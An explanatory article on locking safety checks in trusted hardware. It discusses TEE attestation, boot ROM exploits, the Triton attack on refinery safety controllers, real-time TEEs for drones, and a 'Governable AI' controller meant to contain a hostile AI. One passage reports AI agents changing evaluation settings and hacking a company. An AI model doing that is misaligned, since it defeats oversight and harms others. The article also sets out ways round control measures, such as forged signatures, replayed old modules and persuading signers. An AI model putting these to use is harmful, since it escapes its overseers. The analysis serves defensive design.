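# Locking Safety Checks in Trusted Hardware: What Enclaves Can and Cannot Guarantee

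## What trusted hardware does and what it means to lock a safety check

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code which the rest of the machine's software should be unable to read or change. Phone makers use TEEs to guard fingerprints and payment keys, and cloud companies use them to process customers' data without being able to look at it. Engineers and AI safety researchers have proposed also using TEEs to run safety checks, meaning code that must approve, correct or refuse an action before it takes effect. They hope this would stop the machine's operator, an intruder or an AI system running on the same computer from switching the check off through software.

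Take a robot arm in a workshop. A planning program, which might be an AI model, decides how the arm should move and sends speed commands to the motors. Between the two sits a controller with a short piece of code. It compares each command, and the speed that a sensor on the arm reports, with a limit of 10 centimetres per second, and it refuses anything faster. Safety checks hardly come simpler than this, and someone who controls the software on the machine still has at least six ways to defeat it:

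- edit the code so that the comparison always passes;
- leave the code alone and raise the limit to 10 metres per second;
- send commands to the motors by a route that avoids the check;
- stop the check from running, if the motors then obey whatever arrives;
- feed the check false readings, so that a fast arm looks slow;
- load an old version of the check, with a bug that the manufacturer has since fixed.

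Some robots are physically too weak to do much harm. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), gives the example of robots that can lift only 5 kilograms or move only 10 centimetres per second, and so are unlikely to injure anyone even if their safety training fails. When the motor itself sets the limit, nobody can remove it by editing code. A TEE is an attempt to give some of the same protection to rules that are too complicated, or change too often, to be built into a machine's physical parts.

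### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists faced this problem when many users began sharing one machine. The US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without clearance ran their own programs on them. In 1972 a panel advising the Air Force concluded that commercial systems could not adequately defend against a malicious user who could program the machine. Their operating systems contained 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole computer.

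The panel's solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, a device or another program, and permits only what the program's user is authorized to do. The panel set three conditions for any working version.

1. It must be tamperproof. If anyone can alter it, by program or by hand, no certificate of its security means anything.
2. It must always be invoked, for every program, including the operating system itself.
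3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it until they are satisfied that it is correct.

The speed check is a reference monitor for motors, and five of the six attacks fit the panel's list. Editing the code, raising the limit and loading an old version are all tampering. Sending commands around the check, or stopping it, means the system no longer invokes it. False readings are the exception, because the speed check depends on a sensor and a wire for information about the physical world, while the Air Force's monitor checked requests inside the computer, where the hardware could observe them directly.

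A TEE mainly serves the tamperproof condition. It does not guarantee that the system will run the code inside it. Gloria Z warns that a host (the machine outside the TEE, with its system software and whoever controls it) can start a second virtual machine without monitoring beside the one that passes inspection.

Moving a check into a TEE removes the host's operating system from the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. This makes the base smaller, but the developer can still put any amount of code inside the TEE. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, notes that small protected programs are easier to review, but that developers then adopted frameworks that load entire applications into the TEE, which cancels this advantage.

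### Three meanings of "immutable"

People who propose locked safety checks often call them immutable. The word covers several arrangements that differ in who can still change the speed limit.

At its strictest, locking a safety check means putting it in code that nobody can change. Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes in the silicon. Fuses are tiny links in a chip that the manufacturer can permanently blow to store a key or setting. Every iPhone starts from unchangeable code. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a Boot ROM that the processor runs as soon as it has power and that all later software trusts implicitly. It is the phone's root of trust, the fixed code and keys on which every later check depends.

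In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a use-after-free bug in that ROM. The code went on using a piece of memory after releasing it, which let an attacker run any code on the phone as it started up. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion documented the flaw for the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software vulnerability reports. They listed Apple's A5 through A11 chips as vulnerable, which covers the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X, and knew of no practical fix. The only sure remedy was to replace the device, because nobody can rewrite the ROM.

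The harm was limited. An attacker needed the phone in hand, connected by cable and in a special recovery mode, and a restart undid the changes. Hatleback and colleagues note that data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, stayed out of reach without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. On June 18, 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift released another ROM exploit, usbliter8, for the newer A12 and A13 chips. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it takes under two seconds with a small circuit board plugged into the phone. According to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, it combines a bug in the USB controller with a weakness in how the firmware configures the device. The exploit does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, though the researchers say it opens wider routes for attacking it.

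Software could not change a speed check stored in ROM, even to fix a mistake. If the programmer forgot that a speed can be negative, the arm could run backwards at any speed for as long as it was in use.

"Immutable" can also mean that only someone with a signing key can change the code, as in secure boot. An iPhone's Boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the signature on the next program, the bootloader, which then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a signature fails, the phone stops in a recovery mode and the owner has to restore it over a cable. An intruder without the private key cannot get past these checks by editing files. But the holder of the private key can change the code, and so can a thief who copies the key or a government that compels the holder to sign.

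Last year's version of the speed check, which has a bug, may still have a valid signature. The boot code therefore has to reject any version numbered below a minimum, and store that minimum where an attacker cannot lower it, such as in a row of fuses.

The loosest meaning is that a change leaves a trace. Before each piece of software starts, the piece already running computes a measurement of it: a cryptographic hash, which is a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the input does. The hardware folds each hash into a special register:

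*R*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *H*(next piece of software))

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final number depends on every piece and on their order. A doctored speed check still starts, but it produces a different number. The difference matters only if someone checks the number and can act on it, for instance by withholding a key that the robot needs.

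Real systems usually combine the three. A small ROM verifies signed firmware, and the firmware measures what it loads. This also limits the damage from a bug. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, describes how a manufacturer can repair the changeable part of a TEE under the protection of the fixed part, and how evidence from the repaired TEE then proves that the update took place. A flaw in the fixed part cannot be repaired this way.

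### How a TEE works

The same Consortium paper defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. The paper states that absolute security does not exist. The aim is to make an attack through the host uneconomic or impractical.

Isolation comes from hardware rules about who can access which memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines, can read and write every virtual machine's memory. SEV-SNP, a TEE technology from the chip maker AMD, restricts this access with a table that has one entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each entry records the page's owner, and the processor blocks writes by anyone else (AMD, 2020). The hypervisor can still read the page, but it sees only encrypted bytes.

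The processor decrypts data as it reads it from memory for the program inside the TEE, and encrypts the result before writing it back. In AMD's design, a hardware random number generator creates the key, which stays in registers that software cannot read. Encryption does not hide the pattern of memory accesses, which is one of several side channels, unintended signals from which an attacker may infer a secret.

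Encryption alone also doesn't stop tampering. An attacker who cannot read a page can still overwrite it with junk, or copy the encrypted bytes and put them back later, and the program will decrypt the stale value as if it were current. AMD designed the first version of its technology, from 2016, for a hypervisor that might be buggy but not malicious, so it did not prevent these attacks. SEV-SNP adds the rule that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. AMD designed this rule to hold against attacks from software. Freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest version, is harder to secure against someone with physical access to the wiring.

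A speed limit is no secret, so it may seem odd that a speed check should need encryption at all. It needs it for its keys. The manufacturer fuses a secret into each chip, and the processor derives working keys from it:

key = *F*(fused secret, identity of the code, version number, purpose)

*F* is a one-way function, so anyone who learns the resulting key learns nothing useful about the fused secret. The same inputs on the same chip always give the same key. In Intel's SGX, a protected program requests a key with a special processor instruction, and the processor itself fills in the program's identity, so a doctored speed check that makes the same request gets a different key.

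This makes it possible to seal data, which means encrypting it so that only the same code on the same chip can recover it. The check can seal its settings, store the file on the host and open it again after a restart. SGX can base the key on either of two identities. If the key depends on the exact measurement of the code, even a legitimate update cannot open the old files. If it depends on the developer's signing key, newer versions from that developer can open them, but an older version cannot derive a newer version's keys. This blocks only part of the old-version attack on the robot, because the host keeps the sealed file and can supply last month's copy, with last month's speed limit, which will still open correctly.

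Sealing works within one machine. For anyone further away there is attestation, a signed report by which the hardware tells a distant party which measurement it recorded. Suppose the workshop's safety office wants to know whether the arm is running the approved check. In the procedure that the Confidential Computing Consortium outlines, the exchange goes like this:

1. The office's server connects to the robot and sends a fresh random number.
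2. The robot's host passes the number to the trusted hardware.
3. The hardware puts together a report with the measurement of the code, details of the chip and its firmware, and the random number. It signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The host sends the signed report back.
5. The server verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's public root certificate.
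6. The server compares the measurement with its list of approved versions, and confirms that the report contains the number it sent.

The random number stops the host from replaying a report that it saved before someone tampered with the check. ANSSI adds that the report can carry an encryption key for the connection, so that the server can confirm its messages go to the code it has just verified. The server can then release further secrets only to that code, so the report can be used to prevent tampering as well as record it.

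The host copies the program into memory, and the hardware hashes it at launch to produce the measurement. On confidential virtual machines and later versions of SGX, the host can add memory pages after launch, and ANSSI points out that the report does not reflect them. Developers therefore have to write initial code that verifies any further code before loading it. Gloria Z observes that anyone who holds a chip's signing key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

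### Whom the user has to trust

The main technologies differ less in their cryptography than in the companies and people they leave inside the circle of trust.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a software imitation of one, that stores keys and boot measurements. It cannot run arbitrary programs, so it could report that the robot started with the right speed check but could not run the check itself. The user must trust the TPM's maker and the early boot code that supplies the measurements. In the cloud the TPM is typically virtual, and ANSSI notes that customers cannot review its code.

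Arm TrustZone, common in phones, divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world, and the hardware prevents code in the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. The user must trust the device maker, which generally decides what runs in the secure world. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis because TrustZone does not provide remote attestation of the code.

Intel SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* says SGX aims to protect sensitive computation on a machine where all the privileged software may be malicious. Users must still trust Intel, which makes the processor, its internal firmware and the enclave that signs the reports.

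AMD SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. AMD trusts its own chip and firmware and everything inside the virtual machine, and assumes that all other software on the host may be working together to attack it. Intel TDX does much the same on Intel processors. Its users trust Intel's chip and an Intel-signed module that sits between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines.

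AWS Nitro Enclaves create an isolated virtual machine on a server that the customer rents from Amazon. Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation and Amazon signs the attestation, so the enclave keeps out the customer's own staff and software, but the customer must still trust Amazon. Gloria Z imagines a user who runs an AI assistant in such an enclave. The assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude over the internet, and Anthropic can read them because the enclave doesn't protect data that leaves it.

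In practice, customers often have to trust more parties than they do on paper. Cloud providers usually supply the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. As of October 2025, ANSSI found no cloud offering that let customers audit the machine's entire boot sequence, so a customer who meant to trust only AMD or Intel had to trust the provider too.

The chip makers also state which attackers they assume, and the robot fits those assumptions badly. The Consortium counts simple physical attacks as in scope, such as plugging a hostile device into a port, but excludes chip scraping and electron microscopes. AMD excludes tampering with the memory wiring while the machine runs, because it says such attacks are complex and need considerable access and resources. That is more plausible for a server in a locked data centre than for a robot arm on a workshop floor, where the owner has tools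 and plenty of time. ANSSI concludes that the technology adds a useful layer of defence but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises users who face that threat to choose a provider they trust or run their own hardware.

The host can always stop a safety check that runs in trusted hardware. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can take back control at any moment and can end a virtual machine without its cooperation, but it does not guarantee that the virtual machine will keep running. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani et al. compared the threat models of four such technologies, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and found that all four exclude denial of service against the protected machine. A cloud company could hardly sell the use of its servers if it had no way to take them back.

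Suppose the motor drive obeys only signed commands, and only the speed check has the signing key. Commands that bypass the check then have no signature, and if the host stops the check, the arm stops too. Engineers call this failing closed. A TEE cannot make the host run the check, but it can keep the key secret, so the host cannot issue a valid new command without the check. Each command needs a serial number, or an attacker could record a signed command and replay it. The drive's own code also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Stopping is safer for an arm on a bench than for a drone in the air, which could crash if the check is denied processor time. A sensor could sign its readings in the same way, but the signature would stay valid even if someone distorted the readings by taping a magnet to the sensor.

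| Property | Do TEE makers promise it? | For the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Code integrity at load | Yes, through measurement at launch | A doctored check produces a different measurement |
| Isolation while running | Yes against the host's software, only partly against physical attack | The planning program cannot overwrite the limit in the check's memory |
| Key secrecy | Yes, with exceptions for some side channels and physical attacks | Only the check can sign commands for the motor drive |
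| Evidence | Yes, as long as the attestation keys stay secret | A distant server can tell which version of the check started |
| Correct code | No | A check that overlooks negative speeds passes attestation |
| True inputs | No | A faulty or deceived sensor makes a fast arm look slow |
| Being invoked | No | Motors that accept unsigned commands will obey them without any check |
| Continued running | No | The host can stop the check, and only a fail-closed drive then halts the arm |

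## Safety controllers in a chemical plant and on a drone

Chemical plants run their most important safety checks on separate computers from the ones that control the process. The ordinary control system opens valves, sets temperatures and keeps production going. A second system, called a safety instrumented system, monitors the plant for dangerous conditions such as excessive pressure. When a measurement crosses a limit, it overrides the control system and shuts the process down. Unlike the speed check on the robot arm, it does not check each command in advance.

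*HatMan* (2019), a malware analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that a safety controller, unlike an ordinary industrial controller, often has several main processors, a watchdog that diagnoses faults in the controller itself, and ways of detecting failed inputs and outputs. Its designers also plan how it will fail. Typically, electric power holds a shutdown valve open and a spring closes it when the power goes, so if the controller fails, the plant stops instead of running without protection. The system fails closed, as does a motor drive that ignores unsigned commands.

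### The key switch at Petro Rabigh

In 2017 intruders broke into a system of this kind at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The plant used Tricon controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line. In a March 2019 investigation, E&E News compared them to household circuit breakers because they stop the process without waiting for a human if enough of them detect a problem. Julian Gutmanis, a security contractor who reportedly led the investigation for the oil company Saudi Aramco, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion.

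Each Tricon has a key-operated switch on its front panel. Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains that the controller accepts new programs only when the switch is at PROGRAM, and refuses them in other positions such as RUN. The controllers had little other protection against an intruder. CISA found that the engineers' software reached them over a protocol with no authentication or encryption, so any computer on the safety network could send a program unless the plant had set up a list of permitted addresses. An intruder cannot turn the key over the network, however. The podcast Darknet Diaries describes how someone had to stand at the controller and turn it by hand.

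The intruders at Petro Rabigh compromised at least six controllers. E&E News reports that they could overwrite only devices whose switches had been left in program mode, which engineers need when they install or maintain the system. It is not clear why the switches were still in that position, though leaving them there would have let staff make changes without going to the cabinet each time.

### What the intruders changed

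The intruders had entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy. Around 29 May they used stolen administrator credentials to get into an engineering workstation, from which they could reach the safety controllers. The malware they loaded onto the workstation is now usually called Triton.

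The open switch let them load a program, and a bug let that program change the controller's firmware, which an ordinary program should not be able to do. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an official US advisory, explains that parts of the firmware read data from memory that programs could alter, without verifying that data. Triton used this to gain full privileges and add its own code to the copy of the firmware in the controller's memory. Whoever controlled that code could then change the safety logic while the controller was running.

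CISA found that, once installed, the added code worked in every position of the key switch, including RUN. The firmware accepted or rejected programs based on the switch's position, and the switch evidently did not cut any physical path to the memory. The intruders now controlled the firmware, so turning the key back would not have shut them out, though it would still have blocked other intruders.

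The Tricon also compared the firmware in its memory with the original in ROM, and a mismatch would normally have caused a fault. Triton was able to disable this check because the check was part of the firmware in memory. Hashing the firmware at boot would not have exposed the malware either, because the added code existed only in memory and disappeared on a full restart.

In June 2021, a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, over the attack. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. CISA's analysis of the code is consistent with that alleged aim. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had built a second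 tool to disrupt the process, because physical harm would probably require the process and its safety system to fail together. There is no public evidence of such a tool, although E&E News reports that the intruders had also reached the plant's control system.

### Why the plant shut down

Triton was discovered because it triggered the shutdowns it was allegedly meant to prevent. On 2 June it accidentally tripped one controller, and operations halted. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure. The plant restarted after about a week, while the intruders were still in its network.

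On the evening of 4 August, six controllers shut the plant down again. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the application code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed a validation check. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The plant stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. This time, investigators found Triton.

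Both shutdowns are good evidence for failing closed. The controllers could not distinguish an intruder from a broken part, but they stopped the plant in either case. The shutdowns are much weaker evidence that redundant processors keep intruders out. Engineers add redundant processors to catch hardware faults, and malware without the bugs might have passed the same validation check. Nobody could tell from the shutdown alone why the plant had stopped, which gave the intruders two more months.

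Schneider argued that the attack succeeded because the customer had not followed recommended security practices, according to Security Affairs, but a flaw in Schneider's own firmware also contributed. The company's researchers found the flaw during their investigation, as Dark Reading's *TRITON/TRISIS Attack Used 0-Day Flaw in its Safety Controller System* reported. According to Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild*, the attack needed an older controller with particular firmware, access to the safety network and to a computer on it, and a key left at PROGRAM for long enough. Removing any one of these conditions would have stopped this version of Triton, and turning the key away from PROGRAM was surely the easiest way to do that.

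Schneider fixed the flaw in a version released in June 2018. ICS-CERT relayed Schneider's advice to keep the controllers in locked cabinets and show operators an alarm whenever a switch is at PROGRAM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advised removing and securing the key, and the FBI recommended regular audits of the keys. These measures require staff to monitor the switch's position, which the plant evidently had not done well enough.

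Later Triconex models also require a digital signature on new programs. CISA called this a stopgap at best, because the signing credentials were stored on the engineers' programming workstation. Anyone who took over that workstation, as the intruders at Petro Rabigh did, could sign malicious programs.

### How an operating system can silence a check

The Tricon at least had its own processors, so other software could not use up its computing time. A small drone has little room for a second computer, so one chip may run the camera, the navigation software and the flight controller, which adjusts the motors many times a second to keep the drone level. If an intruder takes over the operating system, the flight controller is also at risk.

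Putting the flight controller in the secure world of Arm TrustZone, the protected half of the processor, would stop the operating system from altering it, but with an ordinary TEE this would not be enough to keep the drone in the air. OP-TEE, a widely used open-source system for TrustZone, relies on Linux, in the normal world, to schedule secure programs. Linux usually also contains the drivers that operate the sensors and motors. A compromised Linux could fail to run the flight controller, run it too late, or withhold the sensor readings it needs. The controller's code would remain intact, so attestation would still produce the correct measurement.

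Designers of TEEs made this choice with phones and servers in mind, where a delay is usually an inconvenience. Ning Zhang, a computer scientist whose group works on the problem, contrasted a credit card with a self-driving car in *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2022). Blocking a credit card is better than letting a thief use it, but losing access to the brakes in a self-driving car at 80 miles per hour is dangerous.

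Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *RT-TEE*, proposed a TEE that also guarantees availability, meaning that critical code gets the processor and the devices in time to do its job. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time System Availability for Cyber-physical Systems using ARM TrustZone*, a short paper accompanying a demonstration, the group lists three things that the hardware must provide:

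1. isolation across the whole system, so that every request to a device has to pass through the TEE;
2. a secure timer that takes the processor back from untrusted software;
3. a clock that untrusted software cannot change, to measure how much time has really passed.

With OP-TEE, the secure world runs only when Linux calls it. RT-TEE removes that dependence by using a timer that interrupts Linux.

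### Guaranteeing time on the processor

A scheduler decides which program runs next. Linux's scheduler is large and complicated, and moving all of it into the secure world would add a lot of code to the trusted computing base. RT-TEE therefore splits scheduling into two layers. The top layer divides processor time between the secure and normal worlds. In the bottom layer, a secure scheduler divides the secure world's time among the critical tasks, while Linux still schedules its own programs. Only the top layer and the secure scheduler need to be trusted.

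The designers then have to show that the secure world's share is large enough. They use compositional schedulability analysis, a method for working out whether tasks will meet their deadlines when their group receives only part of the processor. In a common version of this analysis, the group receives a budget of *B* milliseconds in every period of *P* milliseconds. The longest it can go without any processor time is

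longest wait = 2 × (*P* − *B*)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the secure world gets 3 milliseconds in every 5. In the worst case, it gets them at the start of one period and at the end of the next. A task that becomes ready just after the first slice then waits 4 milliseconds, 2 until that period ends and 2 more in the next. If the flight controller needs 2 milliseconds of computing and no other secure task is ahead of it, it finishes within 6 milliseconds, even if Linux is compromised.

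This holds only if a millisecond of processor time always gets the same amount of work done. Processors can change speed to save power, and at half speed the flight controller would need 4 milliseconds of computing instead of 2. In the same example, it could then take up to 10 milliseconds to finish and miss an 8-millisecond deadline that it met at full speed, even though it received all the processor time it was guaranteed. Wang and colleagues call this a time warping attack. To prevent it, RT-TEE has to control access to the processor's speed settings as well as to the motors.

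### Smaller drivers for the devices

A flight controller must run on time and be able to read its sensors and reach the motors. RT-TEE puts a reference monitor between the software and the devices to check every request. One part checks which device a request is for and what values it contains. Another limits how long an untrusted task can occupy a device, because a long exchange with one sensor could delay an urgent command to a motor.

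Zhang illustrates the first part with a car. The trusted part might accept requests to turn the wheel only from an approved source, by a limited number of degrees and for a limited time, and ignore all other requests.

Drivers are a harder problem, because they are often large and include many features that a flight controller never uses. RT-TEE takes advantage of the repetition in real-time control. A drone reads its barometer the same way each time, so developers can record the messages that pass between processor and sensor during one reading. The secure world then replays those messages whenever it needs a new reading, without the rest of the driver. This presumably works less well for a device that needs an unusual sequence of messages to recover from a fault. *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also describes keeping the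 full drivers to handle requests from untrusted software, but in a sandbox that limits what they can reach.

### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues built RT-TEE for two families of Arm processors, one for larger systems and one for microcontrollers. They tested it on a simulated rover and plane, and on a quadcopter in both simulation and real flight.

The 2023 demonstration shows the protection's value most clearly. The team assumed that an attacker already controlled the normal world and halved the processor's speed while a simulated drone was working out its position. The simulation used sensor data that researchers in Zurich had recorded in a machine hall. With ordinary OP-TEE, the computation fell behind and the drone strayed more than 3 metres from its intended path, far enough to hit the machinery. RT-TEE's monitor blocked the speed change while critical tasks were running, and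 the position error stayed small.

This is convincing evidence that RT-TEE protects against one well-chosen attack. It does not cover false sensor data, a bug in the flight controller or a flaw in the secure world's code. RT-TEE also cannot help with physical failures such as a broken propeller.

The overhead depends on what the secure world has to do. Self-driving vehicles increasingly use graphics processors (GPUs) for tasks such as recognising obstacles, and *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) extends the approach to GPUs. Its system, AvaGPU, can interrupt a GPU task to run a more urgent one. On an Nvidia Jetson board, AvaGPU increased running time by 15.87% on average. Many vehicles can tolerate this slowdown, but their designers have to allow for it when they calculate whether every task will meet its deadline.

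In such designs, programs in the small secure world lack the services of a full operating system, such as files and networking. *Ringmaster* (2026) lets them send requests to Linux and keep running without waiting for the replies. If Linux stops responding, they continue on a minimal kernel with a few small drivers for critical devices. In tests with a drone, the system reduced data throughput by 0 to 3%. According to *Ringmaster*, few real products use TEEs to protect availability.

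### Keeping the check running or failing closed

RT-TEE guarantees that the check runs. Petro Rabigh's controllers were built to shut everything down when they could not function. Both approaches address an attacker who disables a check, but they have different requirements for the machine.

Failing closed needs less trusted code, because nobody has to trust a scheduler or prove that deadlines are met. It also works with ordinary TEEs, whose makers do not guarantee that code will keep running. The drawback is that anyone who can stop the check can stop the machine. At Petro Rabigh, failing closed meant losing ten days of production, on top of the week lost in June.

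Stopping even a refinery carries some risk, because workers then have to restart it. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while staff were restarting a unit. An attacker who could repeatedly shut down a plant would expose its workers to more restarts. Still, engineers design refineries to have a safe stopped state, and running one without a working safety system is far more dangerous than stopping it.

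A quadcopter in flight has no such state. If its motors obey only approved commands and the approvals stop, the motors stop too. A drone 20 metres up would then hit the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 kilometres per hour. Repeating the last approved command would not keep it in the air for long, because a quadcopter needs constant correction to stay level. A car is somewhere in between. It can brake to a halt, but someone has to steer it while it slows down, and stopping in the middle of a motorway is dangerous.

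For machines like these, designers can combine the two approaches. The navigation software, which may be large and untrusted, proposes where to go. A small trusted controller rejects any proposal outside its limits, and if no acceptable one arrives by a deadline, it levels the drone and lands it. The mission fails closed, but the controller must keep running to keep the drone in the air, so it needs guaranteed processor time and its own access to the motors and sensors. Landing takes much less code than flying a whole mission. *System Software Availability Foundations for Real-time Cyber-physical Systems*, which describes the Washington University in St. Louis group's wider project, adopts the same tradeoff, keeping critical processes running while the system loses some functions.

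An attacker could exploit a bug in the trusted controller itself. Security software that detects tampering commonly crashes the affected program, which is sensible for a web browser but could be fatal for a flight controller. *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), by Wang, Li and Zhang, argues that crashing the program is unacceptable when a late computation can cause a catastrophe. Their system, Gecko, is designed to recover from attacks that corrupt a program's memory while disrupting its timing as little as possible, according to Wang in *My Research*.

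Guaranteeing that a check runs can also conflict with proving that it ran. Some small devices can produce a cryptographic proof that a piece of code executed from start to finish. Earlier methods didn't allow the code to be interrupted, because other software might tamper with its data. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) points out that this clashes with real-time control, since an urgent task has to wait while the device produces its proof, and that task may be the one keeping the drone level.

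Uninterruptible code can disrupt a system's timing even when no urgent task is waiting. Many real-time operating systems keep time by counting regular timer interrupts. If trusted code blocks those interrupts, the system can miss some of them, so its clock falls behind and later tasks start at the wrong time. A security feature could therefore disturb a drone's timing with no attacker involved. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) proposes a fix.

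## Governable AI: a rule checker said to be unbreakable by software

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety controller meant to withstand an AI that wants a catastrophe, has the source code of every component and finds every flaw in it. Unlike the intruders at Petro Rabigh, who gave themselves away through bugs in their malware, this AI is assumed to make no such mistakes. The researchers work mainly at Nankai University in Tianjin and are separate from the developers of RT-TEE. They say that if the AI has no physical access, it cannot get a dangerous command past the controller, and they offer a proof.

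This hostility is no longer purely hypothetical. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. Its models also hacked the AI company Hugging Face that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The controller and the signing terminals

The running example is a self-driving car. The AI plans the route on one device. The cameras, radar, steering, motor and brakes all connect to a second device, so the AI can only send requests to that device, called the controller.

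A program on the controller, the rule enforcement module, compares each request from the AI with a set of rules. It passes the command on, corrects it, or replaces it with a safe alternative, which may be no action. It can also return an error so that the AI tries again. One sample rule caps the steering angle at a maximum that depends on the car's speed. If the rule allows 3 degrees at motorway speed, a request for 30 degrees turns the wheels only 3.

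Wang and colleagues want this module to be simple. Its rules allow no recursion or probabilities, and the same inputs always give the same output. The inputs come from a limited set, so developers can test the code exhaustively or prove it correct. An interpreter translates the rules from near-ordinary language, which would let traffic regulators write them without programmers.

The controller has a TPM, and each stage of its startup verifies the next. The module's developers sign the module, and policymakers sign the rules. Each group uses its own signing terminal, a computer that stays offline and can be switched off between signings. The signer plugs in a USB key whose chip generated the private key and never releases it. The terminal hashes the file, the chip signs the hash, and someone carries the file and signature to the controller. The route doesn't need protection, because any change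 to the file makes the signature invalid. The module also checks the version number before it accepts new rules.

For important rules, the design can require signatures from *M* of *N* authorised people. If it requires three of five, a thief must steal three USB keys, and the group can lose two and still issue updates. Wang and colleagues suggest that a parliament could use this to require a majority.

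The arrangement addresses CISA's complaint about later Triconex controllers, whose signing credentials were on the same workstation that an intruder would take over. The remaining weakness is that the chip signs whatever hash it receives, so the signer depends on the terminal to show the right file.

### Three assumptions

Wang and colleagues state their assumptions openly:

- H1: the AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
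- H2: the AI attacks only through software and networks. This includes attacks in which software targets hardware.
- H3: people can write a reasonable set of safety rules for the risks they foresee, and full enforcement of those rules would keep the controlled system from threatening society.

Putting the controller on a separate device is easy and gives it its own processor, so the AI's machine cannot deprive it of computing time. But the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh were also separate devices, and the intruders reached them over the network.

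In Wang and colleagues' example, H2 excludes a robot that solders the AI's output to the motors' control circuits. It also excludes manipulation of people, since an AI that talks a signer into approving a bad rule has attacked neither software nor a network. This is an odd gap when the adversary has unlimited intelligence and a talent for deception. Requiring several signatures helps if one signer is gullible or corrupt, but helps less if the same argument persuades all of them.

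### The proof

Write *c* for the AI's command, *s* for the state of the car and *q* for the approved rules. The function rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) gives the command that should reach the car after any correction. In plain steps, the proof goes:

1. The trusted platform loads a module only if the developers' signature matches the module's hash.
2. No two files have the same hash, so the loaded module is the approved one.
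3. The module verifies the policymakers' signature on the rules in the same way, so the loaded rules are *q*.
4. By definition, the approved module turns each command *c* in state *s* into rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*).
5. By H3, rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) is acceptable for every *c* and every *s*.
6. Every command that reaches the car is therefore acceptable, whatever the AI sent.

The AI's intelligence does not matter at step 5, because "every *c*" already includes any command a cleverer AI could choose. This part of the idea is sound, and it explains why simple checks are appealing. The robot arm's controller rejects a speed of 2 metres per second no matter how the planner arrived at it.

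The printed proof has some easily repaired slips, such as a final step that cites itself as a premise. The bigger gap is in its treatment of signatures. The axioms include that each public key has one private key, that verifying reverses signing, and that hashes never collide, but they omit the property that makes signatures useful, that nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. Wang and colleagues mention this property elsewhere, as something researchers have established for standard algorithms. In their formula for loading, however, the signature on file is already a genuine signature on the approved module. The formulas cannot express an AI that forges a signature for its own module, or one that reinstalls an old, faulty module with a genuine signature.

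### How much H3 assumes

Steps 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the car runs the approved code with the approved rules. The further claim that this makes the car safe only restates H3 in symbols. Wang and colleagues accept this, writing that whether the rules are comprehensive is "not a technical issue" and is outside their scope, but that is most of what people would want a proof of safety to establish.

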